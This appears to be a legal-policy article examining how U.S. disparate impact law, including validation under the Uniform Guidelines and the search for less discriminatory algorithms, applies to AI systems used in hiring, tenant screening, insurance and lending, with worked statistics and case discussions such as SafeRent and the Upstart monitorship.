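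An employer that uses the system's scores to decide whom to hire would have outcomes only for people the system favoured. In the cleanest study, the employer would score every applicant, ignore the scores when hiring, and check the results a year later. Few employers will pay for that, although a company could set aside a small share of interviews for randomly chosen applicants.

The Guidelines also warn against methods that overstate validity by taking advantage of chance. If a vendor tests 2,000 useless inputs at the 5 percent level, about 100 will look significant. The Guidelines' remedies, large samples and testing on fresh data, are standard practice in machine learning, so a competent vendor should have little trouble applying them.

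**Content validation** shows that the selection method is itself a sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. An AI system that grades a realistic scheduling exercise for warehouse supervisors could qualify if someone had also checked its grading. A résumé score usually could not, because mentioning forklift safety on a résumé does not demonstrate it, and weighting hundreds of inputs by their statistical usefulness does not make them a sample of the job. The Guidelines also rule out content validation for traits such as personality, judgment and leadership.

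**Construct validation** applies to traits such as conscientiousness. The employer has to show both that the system measures the trait and that people with more of it do the particular job better. This includes models that infer personality from a video or a writing sample. Vendors can often show that their score agrees with a personality questionnaire, but that is evidence only that the system measures the trait.

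Under any of these methods, an employer needs more evidence to justify ranking applicants than to justify screening them. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), the Second Circuit refused to let New York City hire police officers in order of their exam scores, because small differences in score did not reliably predict who would do the job better. Under the Guidelines too, evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify a ranked list, and most AI hiring systems produce ranked lists.

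### What a correlation of 0.20 shows

Suppose the logistics company commissions a proper criterion study and finds a correlation of 0.20 between the system's scores and supervisors' ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one measure that the other explains:

r² = 0.20² = 0.04

The scores explain 4 percent of the variance in ratings, and the other 96 percent comes from elsewhere. That sounds worthless, but the company is choosing 2,160 people from 8,000, and a weak signal helps when there are so many choices to make. If half of all applicants would make satisfactory supervisors, and scores and ratings follow bell curves, the results would be roughly these:

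| Correlation | Variance explained | Satisfactory among the 2,160 advanced | Satisfactory among the 5,840 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 55% | 48% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 60% | 46% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 70% | 43% |

At 0.20, the company gets about 210 more satisfactory candidates than it would by lottery. It also turns away about 2,700 people who would have done the job well.

Few hiring methods do much better. Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of studies in 2022 and found an average correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, the best common method, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Those figures are adjusted upward for unreliable ratings, because random error in the ratings lowers the measured correlation. If two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate at 0.60, the same adjustment raises the company's 0.20 to 0.20/√0.60, or about 0.26. Since that is higher than the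 figure for unstructured interviews, a court that rejected the company's score as too weak would have trouble explaining why those interviews are lawful.

The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they generally require statistical significance at the 5 percent level. A correlation of 0.20 reaches that level with about 97 employees. With 10,000 employees, even a correlation of 0.02 is significant, although it explains only 0.04 percent of the variance. The drafters foresaw this and made a low correlation found in a large sample "subject to close review if it has a large adverse impact". The Ninth Circuit similarly wrote in *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985) that a greater impact calls for a higher correlation.

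The score's impact on Black applicants is large relative to the difference in performance it predicts. Selection rates of 30 and 18 percent imply that Black applicants score about 0.39 standard deviations lower on average. At a correlation of 0.20, that gap predicts ratings only 0.08 standard deviations lower, yet Black applicants are 40 percent less likely to get an interview. A correlation of 0.20 would probably satisfy a lenient court if the ratings were sound, but a court that weighs the impact against the evidence could well find it too low.

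Biased ratings undermine this calculation. If Black and white supervisors at the company did equally good work, a quarter of them were Black, and managers rated Black supervisors half a standard deviation too low, a score that only separated white from Black supervisors would correlate with the ratings at 0.21. It would pass the company's study by a slightly wider margin than the real system did, while predicting nothing about anyone's work. Real proxies separate the groups less cleanly and would have a smaller correlation with the ratings, but part of any 0.20 correlation could come from biased ratings.

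More data will not reveal the bias, because it is in the ratings used to test the score. The company needs a second criterion that managers' opinions affect less, such as error rates or safety incidents, and should check whether the score predicts that too. The Guidelines require employers to consider possible bias in their criteria and to develop supervisors' rating methods carefully. The employer has the burden of persuasion, so doubts about the ratings should count against the employer. In practice, plaintiffs need an expert to raise those doubts, and the driver in *El* lost because he did not have one.

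### Whether prediction is justification enough

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst criticised the law for making the defence easy to meet for employers who use data-mining models. A court would ask whether the target is job-related and whether the model predicts it, and the second is usually easy to show because models are built to predict their targets. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued instead in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that the defence should require more than correlation. Such models are designed to find correlations, so accepting correlation as proof of job-relatedness would not test them at all. She would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that no flaw in the data or in the model's construction is biasing its results.

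Barocas and Selbst's account predicts what courts would do much better for some systems than for others. It fails where the label is recruiters' choices. It is doubtful where the label is supervisors' ratings, since the Court in *Albemarle* rejected a study for relying on vague ratings. It works best for the commuting rule, where the label is length of service. That is an objective record, and the Guidelines let employers use it as a criterion without a full job analysis if they show that it matters to the business.

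Even if distance predicts turnover, the size of the effect should matter. If 70 percent of supervisors who live within fifteen miles stay for a year, compared with 60 percent of those who live farther away, the correlation between distance and staying is about 0.10 in magnitude. Yet the system advances the nearer applicants at six times the rate of the others. Proving that the correlation exists would not show that the company needs to weigh distance so heavily.

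The statutory text supports Kim's position, because "job related for the position in question" suggests some connection with the work. The recruiting company Gild found that an interest in a particular Japanese manga site predicted strong programming. The pattern may have been real, but reading manga isn't part of a programmer's job, and the pattern could disappear as soon as the site's readership changed. If women visited the site less often, hiring on this basis would also deny some of them jobs for a reason that nobody could defend as a qualification.

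Precedent gives less help to a claimant who demands an intuitive explanation of why a selection method works. An employer can meet the standard quoted in *Albemarle* by showing a significant correlation with important work behaviour, and psychologists were building questionnaires from whichever answers predicted success long before machine learning. Requiring an intuitive explanation would also favour methods such as unstructured interviews, which are easy to explain but predict rather badly.

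Kim's more modest proposal, that the employer should have to justify its data, seems right and requires no new law. The 1991 Act already puts the burden of persuasion on the employer, and in *Albemarle* the Court examined the criterion, the sample and the jobs studied to decide whether a correlation deserved any weight. Most models that would fail Kim's test would also fail a careful application of *Albemarle*. The exception is an accurate model with a clean label but no sensible explanation, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

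### Borrowed studies and updated models

Most deployers will not run their own studies but will rely on the vendor's, usually based on other companies' workers. The Guidelines allow this if job analyses show that people in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours. In *Friend v. Leidinger* (1978), the Fourth Circuit let Richmond, Virginia, rely on a firefighting test validated in California because the work was essentially the same. The Sixth Circuit was stricter in *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box Co.* (1989). It rejected evidence from the employer's expert, who argued that research showed general ability tests to be valid for clerical work everywhere but had never visited the company or studied its office jobs.

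A vendor's validation study of software engineers would do little to support the logistics company's defence. A study of warehouse supervisors at a competitor would be much better, but a shared job title is not enough, because "supervisor" might mean scheduling forty people at one firm and mostly packing boxes at another. A vendor's reputation is not enough either. The Guidelines specifically rule out promotional literature, testimonials and customer numbers as evidence of validity.

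The study must also measure skills that the job requires. In *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (2016), the Seventh Circuit rejected an outside firm's validation of a physical test for paramedics. The firm had compared test results with performance on sample tasks, but the city had not shown that those tasks reflected the skills paramedics use at work. Employers bear this risk even when they had no part in the study. If the vendor withholds its validation data as a trade secret, the employer may have no defence at trial. Deployers would be wise to secure access to those data in the contract.

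Updates cause a problem that paper tests never had. A study validates the version that produced the scores, and a vendor may have retrained the model several times since. Employers might argue that the new version ranks people almost exactly as the old one did. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a is the correlation between the two versions' scores and b is the old version's correlation with performance, the new version's correlation with performance can lie anywhere in the range:

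ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With a = 0.98 and b = 0.20, the range is from almost zero to 0.39. The extremes are unlikely, but when the original relationship is this weak, a small change in the rankings could remove most of it. It is better to keep the study's records and rescore them with each new version, which takes little work once the data exist. A system built on a language model needs the same check whenever the underlying model or the prompt changes. The Guidelines set no expiry date for a study. They direct employers to consider whether the job or the labour market has changed, but do not mention tests that change by themselves.

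### The Uniform Guidelines after 2026

Much of this framework comes from the Guidelines, which the federal government is dismantling. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared them unlawful and took the view that aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumptively job-related, so a rational business purpose is enough to justify them. The opinion is not law, but a labour economist interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) thought companies might now feel free to use more kinds of tests.

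The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal civil service hiring, acted first. Its interim rule removing references to the Guidelines from its regulations took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The rule changes less than it appears to, because OPM kept its requirements that selection methods be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, which is much of what the Guidelines require.

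The EEOC has split its own rescission of the Guidelines into two parts. It plans to repeal the sections on adverse impact and validation by a final rule, without having published a proposal, and to take public comments only on ending the record-keeping duties. Its brief explanation for the repeal was that the Guidelines predate the 1991 Act, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026). The agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no report of a final rule had appeared by early December. Until one takes effect, the Guidelines remain in the regulations. On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unlawful, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of the record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

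Repealing the Guidelines would leave the defence intact, because it is in the statute. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that employers would lose a safe harbour, a method of proof that courts had long accepted, and considers it an open question whether judges will keep using the Guidelines' principles. They probably will for some time. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court gave the EEOC's earlier guidelines "great deference". Courts would no longer do that after *Loper Bright*, but the Court's criticisms of the paper mill's study are themselves precedent. Over decades, appeals courts have also written the Guidelines' rules on cutoffs, ranking and borrowed studies into their own decisions.

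On newer questions, judges would probably turn to experts and their professional standards, chiefly the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. The *Principles* allow more use of evidence gathered at other workplaces than the Uniform Guidelines do, so an employer that relies on a vendor's study might do better under them. However, California's employment regulations have long adopted the Uniform Guidelines by reference, so a vendor with customers there may have to meet the 1978 Guidelines even after the EEOC abandons them.

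## Showing that a less discriminatory system was available

Even if the logistics company convinces a court that its score is job-related, the applicants can win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the company "refuses to adopt" it. Plaintiffs have rarely won at this step. AI systems may improve their chances, because an expert can build a different model and run it on the same applications.

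### What "equally effective" and "refuses to adopt" mean

The words "equally effective" come from Justice O'Connor's opinion for four justices in *Watson* (1988), not from Title VII. Her opinion also counted an alternative's cost and other burdens against it. A majority adopted her position in *Wards Cove* on June 5, 1989, but Congress then told courts to apply the law as it stood on June 4. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) infer that an alternative can qualify even if it performs slightly differently and costs something, though they admit that the earlier law was itself unclear.

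The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strict view, inserting "equally effective" in brackets when it quotes the statute. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the alternative serves the employer's goals "just as well", taking cost into account, and would lose if that was reasonably debatable. The Office reasons that an employer that rejects a less effective or more expensive option probably does so for that reason and not because of race. That follows if the claim exists only to expose hidden intent, but the employer in *Griggs* lost even though the courts had found no discriminatory intent.

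Lower courts have asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC's withdrawn AI guidance used "comparably effective". Courts have also disagreed about cost. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), the Fourth Circuit held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice.

What counts as refusing an alternative is just as unsettled, since an employer cannot refuse something it has never heard of. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), the Seventh Circuit read the statute to require that the employer had an opportunity to adopt the alternative. On that reading, applicants whose expert builds a better model during the lawsuit might get an order changing future hiring but no back pay for earlier rejections. They would have a stronger case with a vendor's records showing that its developers tested a less discriminatory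 version and shelved it. A deployer usually can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can move the cutoff, switch off a feature or buy another product.

Before AI, plaintiffs mostly had to guess what a different procedure would have done. The officers in *Allen* wanted Chicago to promote more police sergeants on merit ratings and fewer on exam scores, but could not show that this would produce equally qualified sergeants. In the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a witness testified that giving New Haven's oral exam more weight would have put Black firefighters in line for promotion, but the Court found no evidence that the new weighting would be equally valid. In *Lopez*, the First Circuit rejected more elaborate assessments for police sergeants, which were expensive and might not have narrowed the gap.

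The Boston officers challenging the hair test had more success with a modest proposal to add follow-up urine tests for the few people whose hair tested positive. The First Circuit thought a factfinder could accept that as a less discriminatory alternative.

### Many models with similar accuracy

Many different models can predict an outcome about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. Two models might each misjudge a different set of 2,000 of the logistics company's 8,000 applicants. If one wrongly rejects fewer Black applicants and more white applicants than the other, using it reduces the disparity without reducing accuracy. The random numbers used in training can affect which model a developer gets.

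A developer who compares models only on accuracy won't necessarily choose the one with the smallest disparity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model drawn at random from those with near-best accuracy may be far more discriminatory than the least discriminatory of them. Black and colleagues argue that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists.

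Employers might answer that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict whenever one group has more qualified applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated when that conflict becomes unavoidable. They measure a model's utility as the share of good candidates it selects, minus λ times the share of poor candidates it selects, where λ is the relative cost of a bad choice. A rule with no disparity and at least the same utility exists as long as the current model's utility is no higher than:

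U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and poor candidates. The shares of good candidates in each group are b₁ and b₂, with b₁ the higher. Suppose λ is 1, and 50 percent of 600 applicants in group A and 40 percent of 400 in group B would do the job well. Then U* is about 0.93. The logistics company's score, with its correlation of 0.20, has a utility of about 0.11.

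The company therefore can't argue that a less discriminatory alternative is mathematically impossible. But the formula covers every possible way of choosing people, including rules that nobody could find without knowing in advance who will succeed, so the applicants still need a model that works.

### How a search works

A developer starts with the current model, changes something, retrains it and compares the new version's accuracy and impact ratio with the old one's. The developer can make four main kinds of change:

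- **Features.** Remove or add inputs, or test many combinations of them.
- **Target.** Predict something else, such as safety incidents instead of length of service. Black and colleagues cite a study of tax audits in which predicting the amount of unpaid tax, instead of whether there was any, reduced disparities without new data.
- **Cutoff.** Advance more people, at the cost of more interviews. The cutoff has to be the same for everyone, because Title VII forbids different cutoffs by race.
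- **Fairness penalty.** Train the model to minimise its prediction error plus w times the gap in selection rates. A larger w puts more pressure on the gap.

Developers need data on race to measure the gap, and whether they may lawfully use it in this way is disputed.

The logistics company could start with distance from the warehouse. Suppose that 70 percent of applicants within fifteen miles would stay for a year, compared with 60 percent of the others, and that nothing else in the application predicts staying. The company still wants to interview 2,160 people:

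| Weight on distance | Advanced, near / far | White / Black rate | Impact ratio | Would stay a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 36% / 6% | 30% / 18% | 0.60 | 1,498 |
| Reduced | 30% / 20% | 28% / 24% | 0.86 | 1,464 |
| None | 27% / 27% | 27% / 27% | 1.00 | 1,447 |

Reducing the weight would give 120 more Black applicants an interview, but the company would miss out on 34 people who would have stayed, about 2 percent of the total. The company might avoid this trade-off by collecting better information, such as which shifts applicants can work.

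### Whether one lost success matters

A harder case is one in which the loss is almost too small to measure. Suppose 600 people in group A and 400 in group B apply for 200 places:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Succeed in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 150 (25%) | 50 (12.5%) | 0.50 | 140 |
| Model 2 | 132 (22%) | 68 (17%) | 0.77 | 139 |

Model 2 still fails the four-fifths rule, but an alternative only has to reduce the disparity. A literal reading of "equally effective" excludes Model 2, because 139 is less than 140.

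The data aren't precise enough to support that reading. If the models' choices overlap as much as possible, both select the same 182 people and each selects 18 others. Perhaps 12 of Model 1's 18 would succeed, compared with 11 of Model 2's. The standard error of that difference is about 2.9 people, so a difference of one is almost no evidence about which model is better. The employer would need results for about 6,400 places before a loss of one success in 200 became statistically significant.

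The 139 would also be an estimate. An employer that used Model 1 never hired the 18 extra people from group B, so nobody knows how they would have done. An expert could estimate their success from similar people the employer did hire, but the employer could still call the alternative's effectiveness debatable, which would be enough under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading.

A court that requires only substantially equal validity should accept Model 2. The employer has to justify Model 1 with the same sort of data, and if those data can't distinguish the two models, the employer has no business reason based on them to prefer Model 1, whose gap in selection rates is two and a half times as large. Very large employers and vendors may have enough data to prove that a tiny loss of validity is real. They would then have to explain why the loss matters, much as plaintiffs may have to explain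 why a tiny disparity matters.

### What searches have found

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search. They retrained standard models on random samples of the data and, from each group of 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest disparity on data not used in training. They then measured that model on a third set of data.

When models used U.S. census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, the gap in selection rates shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Utility rose slightly for random forests, which average many decision trees, and fell for logistic regression, a simpler method. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the disparity was small to begin with, the gap didn't shrink significantly on new data for any model.

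These results show why a court can't accept an alternative just because it looks better on past applications. A model flexible enough to memorise those applications can appear perfectly accurate and equal but be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues would therefore require that an alternative be "reasonably projected" to match the original's accuracy and significantly reduce the disparity.

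The same experiment shows that a developer who searches in good faith will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, so shelved models are weaker evidence of refusal than they first appear. On the census data, the search picked the version that later proved least discriminatory only 30 to 73 percent of the time, and on the German data it almost never did.

Employers may also object that a search could go on forever. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly in every case. But Laufer and colleagues proved that someone with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to it. In 2024, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a method for lenders that uses exact optimisation to search among linear models, which add up weighted inputs. It limits both how often the model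 approves bad borrowers and how often it rejects good ones. Because the method works on a fixed dataset, its result still needs checking on new data.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out that a developer can reasonably stop searching when the expected reduction in the gap from training one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. If training a model costs $50 and reducing the gap by one point is worth $10,000, the search should end when the expected reduction falls below 0.005 points. Their procedure uses the models trained so far to put an upper limit on the expected reduction, and a company could show that limit to a court.

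In tests of the procedure on public data about income, employment and mortgages, disparity often differed by about 20 percent between the best and worst retrained models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5 percent. After about 60 models, each additional one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Training about 4 million models cost roughly $165 in computing. Commercial lenders have far more data, so each model would cost more to train and retraining would probably change the disparity less. The procedure also covers only repeated runs of one training method, so a company that stops after 60 models may still have missed a better prediction target or set of features.

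### Lending and the Upstart monitorship

Lenders have the most experience with these searches. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Others did much less, and several complained that regulators had never explained how to test. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some lenders instead accept an alternative if its performance is within the original's margin of error, or if it beats an earlier model the lender used. Lenders developed these practices under federal credit rules that stopped recognising disparate impact in July 2026.

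The best public record of a search for a less discriminatory version of a working commercial model comes from Upstart, whose AI evaluates applicants for personal loans. Its model used information about borrowers' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black colleges paid more than similar applicants, but Upstart disputed this. That December, the group, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Upstart agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor.

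According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor found no input that acted as a close proxy for race, but Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates. The monitor then looked for alternative models by testing combinations of inputs and different training settings. It ruled out any alternative that performed meaningfully worse, created or worsened a significant disparity for another group, or predicted risk much less accurately for one group than another. It found a model that would probably have reduced the disparity for Black applicants with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished, so the monitor did not recommend that alternative.

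Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including searching for a less discriminatory model whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.90. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative may lose. The monitor calculated a range within which the current model was likely to perform, and would accept any alternative that performed within that range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly and measure the uncertainty in the difference. It said its lenders and investors depend on the most accurate predictions possible.

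The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. If Model 1 has 140 successes out of 200, chance alone could produce anything from about 127 to 153, so an alternative with 130 successes would qualify under a simplified version of the monitor's test. But if the two models differed on only 18 people, a direct comparison could show that the loss of ten successes was unlikely to be due to chance.

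Upstart's method detects a loss of accuracy more precisely than the monitor's. The monitor's range would also, oddly, require a lender with less data to accept a larger loss of accuracy. But the monitor was right that a loss can be real and still too small to affect the business. The monitor's alternative model predicted defaults about as well as Upstart's, and the measured loss appeared in a metric that combined defaults with early repayment.

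A better standard may be the drop in performance that the company already accepts in its own models. The monitor gave the example of a lender that considers a model acceptable unless its performance has dropped by more than 5 percent. That lender would struggle to explain why a 1 percent drop is unacceptable when it comes from reducing a disparity.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, is less optimistic than Black and colleagues. In its experience, less discriminatory models commonly perform somewhat worse on the lender's chosen metric, because the lender optimised the original model for that metric. Relman Colfax expects that lenders will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative if courts demand strictly equal performance, but it acknowledged that a court might demand this.

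### Whether the company should have to search

Black and colleagues would instead make a company show, as part of its justification at the second step, that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before deployment. They argue that a company can hardly call a model necessary if it could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Developers already compare many versions for accuracy, so also comparing disparities adds little work. By contrast, the monitor needed almost two years even with Upstart's cooperation, and a plaintiff would face a company trying to keep its model secret.

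What counts as reasonable would depend on the size of the disparity, the company's resources and common practice in its industry. A company could not justify keeping the discriminatory model by pointing to the money it had already spent on it.

Some precedent makes employers responsible for considering alternatives. *Lorillard* required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. The Uniform Guidelines tell employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), the Eighth Circuit required a meat company to show that other safety measures could not have produced the same result as its strength test.

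The 1991 text is the main obstacle because it makes alternatives a separate step and requires plaintiffs to prove them. A court could more easily treat a company's failure to search for alternatives as a reason to doubt its claim of necessity than rule against the company on that ground alone. California's employment regulations similarly make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence, but do not require a search.

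### Building an alternative without the training data

Applicants don't always need to train a new model. If they get the vendor's older versions in discovery, their expert can run them all on the same applications and may find one that was about as accurate with a smaller disparity. That version would clearly have been available. A competitor's product could also be the alternative. If the company lets applicants run the system, the expert can also change the cutoff or remove an input.

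If the court allows only limited access, applicants could try the method in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* by Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025). Their expert needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of how large the contested model is and how much data the vendor trained it on. The expert then trains as few as seven small models with different fairness penalties and plots each one's prediction error against its gap in selection rates. The best results form a curve showing the lowest error possible at each gap.

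The expert then estimates where the curve would lie for a model as large as the vendor's. According to the paper's formula, most of the curve's shape depends on the applicants and not on the model. Size and data mainly shift the whole curve up or down, in proportion to:

1/N^α + 1/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training examples, and the expert estimates α and β from the small models. If the vendor's model has a much larger gap than the curve gives for the same level of error, a model with that error and a smaller gap should exist.

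Cen and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic data, and it held even when some of their assumptions failed. They don't know whether courts would accept the result. An employer cannot adopt a curve, so a judge could reasonably find that it falls short of the statute's requirement. The curve would be more useful for persuading the judge to grant access to the full training data, since it gives a specific reason to expect that a search for a less discriminatory system would succeed.

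However the applicants build their alternative, they need to test it on applications it has never seen. Laufer and colleagues point out that courts usually have no such data, because both sides have already examined all of it. But the logistics company keeps receiving applications, so a judge could have both experts hand over their final models on the same day and compare the models on the next three months' applicants. The disparity could be measured as soon as the models had scored those applicants, but the parties would have to wait longer to learn which hires did the job well.

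## How claims over housing, insurance, credit and advertising systems have fared

None of the leading cases outside employment has reached a comparison of two models. They have settled before that stage, ended on the question of who made the decision, or slowed down while the parties argued about what software the defendant used.

### Louis v. SafeRent

In spring 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, tried to rent an apartment in Massachusetts. She received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy (Fortune, 2024). The service was SafeRent Solutions, which scores applicants for landlords based largely on credit history. Louis sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the management company replied that it could not override the result.

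A voucher commits a public housing authority to pay part of a tenant's rent. According to *Past Cases*, a page from Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represented Louis, SafeRent's score did not account for vouchers, and landlords could not adjust it to do so. The firm says the authorities pay, on average, more than 73 percent of the rent directly to the landlord. At that share, the tenant of a $2,000-a-month apartment would owe about $540, so a poor credit record is a much weaker reason to expect unpaid rent.

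Louis and another applicant, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022. They alleged that the score hurt Black and Hispanic renters because those groups have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to hold vouchers. SafeRent responded that landlords decide whom to accept. The Justice Department, which still supported disparate impact claims at the time, backed the applicants' reading of the Fair Housing Act. On July 26, 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the race claim proceed, along with a claim under a Massachusetts law that protects people with housing subsidies.

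Kelley approved a settlement on November 20, 2024, in which SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million and admitted no fault. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores for voucher holders, or recommendations to accept or decline them based on those scores. Customers who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). An outside organisation that the plaintiffs accept must validate any replacement score SafeRent introduces.

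These terms address the score's failure to account for vouchers, but not its use of credit history. A Black applicant without a voucher can still get a low score because of old debts, and would need a new lawsuit to challenge it. SafeRent also never had to show that its score predicted missed rent among voucher holders, which would have been the central question at the business-necessity stage.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) certified two classes, one of voucher holders and one of Black and Hispanic voucher holders, "for purposes of settlement only". Judge Kelley therefore did not have to decide whether people rejected by different landlords could sue together if SafeRent objected. Judge Lin now faces a similar question in *Workday*.

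### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

SafeRent, under its former name CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, won a judgment in Connecticut on July 20, 2023, six days before Kelley ruled against it in Massachusetts. The Connecticut case concerned CrimSAFE, a product that searches criminal records for landlords. On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit upheld the judgment on the housing claims because the landlord, WinnResidential, had made the decision that kept Mikhail Arroyo out.

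WinnResidential rejected Arroyo in April 2016. His mother, Carmen, did not learn until December that the reason was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. WinnResidential let him move in the following June, after she complained to a state agency, and later settled with her. In 2018, she and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued only the vendor.

The evidence was mixed on whether WinnResidential or CoreLogic had made the decision. WinnResidential told the state agency that it did not know the facts behind applicants' criminal records because it trusted CoreLogic's reports, which included a "lease decision". But the report on Arroyo also included instructions for the landlord to check that the records applied to him and to follow its own screening policies.

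After a ten-day trial without a jury, Judge Vanessa Bryant found the link between CoreLogic and the rejection too tenuous. She treated this as a question of whether the Fair Housing Act covered CoreLogic. On appeal, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* supported the plaintiffs. The Second Circuit agreed with the plaintiffs that Bryant had framed the issue wrongly, but it saw no error in her finding on causation. Because appeals courts overturn such findings only for clear error, another trial judge could reach the opposite result for a product that leaves landlords less control.

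Neither court decided whether screening with CrimSAFE fell more heavily on Hispanic applicants. The claim about Black applicants depended on the Center, because the Arroyos are Hispanic, and it ended when the Second Circuit held that the Center lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic and teaching people about criminal-record screening, but the court ruled that an organisation cannot create an injury by choosing to spend money this way. The Center had tried to withdraw its claims five months after oral argument, but the court refused. Fair housing groups in New York, Connecticut and Vermont now need to show that a screening system directly disrupts their own services, such as counselling, or find an affected applicant who will sue.

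The Massachusetts and Connecticut rulings are compatible. CrimSAFE applied criteria the landlord had chosen, while SafeRent chose the criteria for its own score, and Louis's prospective landlord said it could not override the result. Judge Kelley also had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, whereas Judge Bryant had heard the evidence at trial. SafeRent might also have won a trial if its records had shown that landlords often accepted people with low scores.

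### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 over how it handled her insurance claim. Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner in the state, joined the case in March 2023. They allege that the company uses algorithms to predict fraud and decide which claims need more scrutiny, and that these algorithms flag Black homeowners more often. A storm in March 2022 blew the roof membrane off Wynn's townhouse and three neighbouring ones. Her claim took about three months longer to resolve than that of a white neighbour also insured by State Farm.

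The complaint relies on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm homeowners in the Midwest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) reports the results, which the table below restates as favourable outcomes so that they give impact ratios:

| Outcome | White | Black | Impact ratio | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
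| Claim processed within a month | 39% | 30% | 0.77 | Under 5% |
| No request for extra material | 54% | 36% | 0.67 | Under 1% |
| Fewer contacts with employees | 51% | 42% | 0.82 | Under 10% |

Judge Virginia Kendall called all three disparities statistically significant, although the third does not meet the usual 5 percent threshold. State Farm objected that the survey might not have controlled for other differences between the homeowners. Such differences could matter a great deal, since a large roof claim takes longer than a claim for a broken window. But Kendall held that plaintiffs need only show a plausible disparity at this stage.

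The judge was similarly lenient about how the plaintiffs identified the practice and connected it to the delays. They had named the decision to automate claims processing with algorithmic tools, and she did not require them to say which tool was at fault. She also accepted general allegations that fraud-detection algorithms are prone to bias as enough to connect State Farm's tools with the delays. The survey could not establish that connection because it asked homeowners about their experiences, not about State Farm's software.

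The harder question was whether the Fair Housing Act covers slow handling of insurance claims. Kendall dismissed the women's claims under two of the Act's provisions. One protects the availability of a home, and neither woman had adequately alleged that State Farm's conduct forced her out of hers. The other covers loans and "other financial assistance", which under Seventh Circuit precedent does not include insurance. Kendall allowed the claim to proceed under a third provision, which covers services connected with the sale of a home, because mortgage lenders require homeowners to have insurance.

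Kendall relied on a 1992 Seventh Circuit decision that gave great weight to a HUD regulation. After *Loper Bright*, State Farm could ask the appeals court to reconsider that decision, but trial judges in Illinois still have to follow it.

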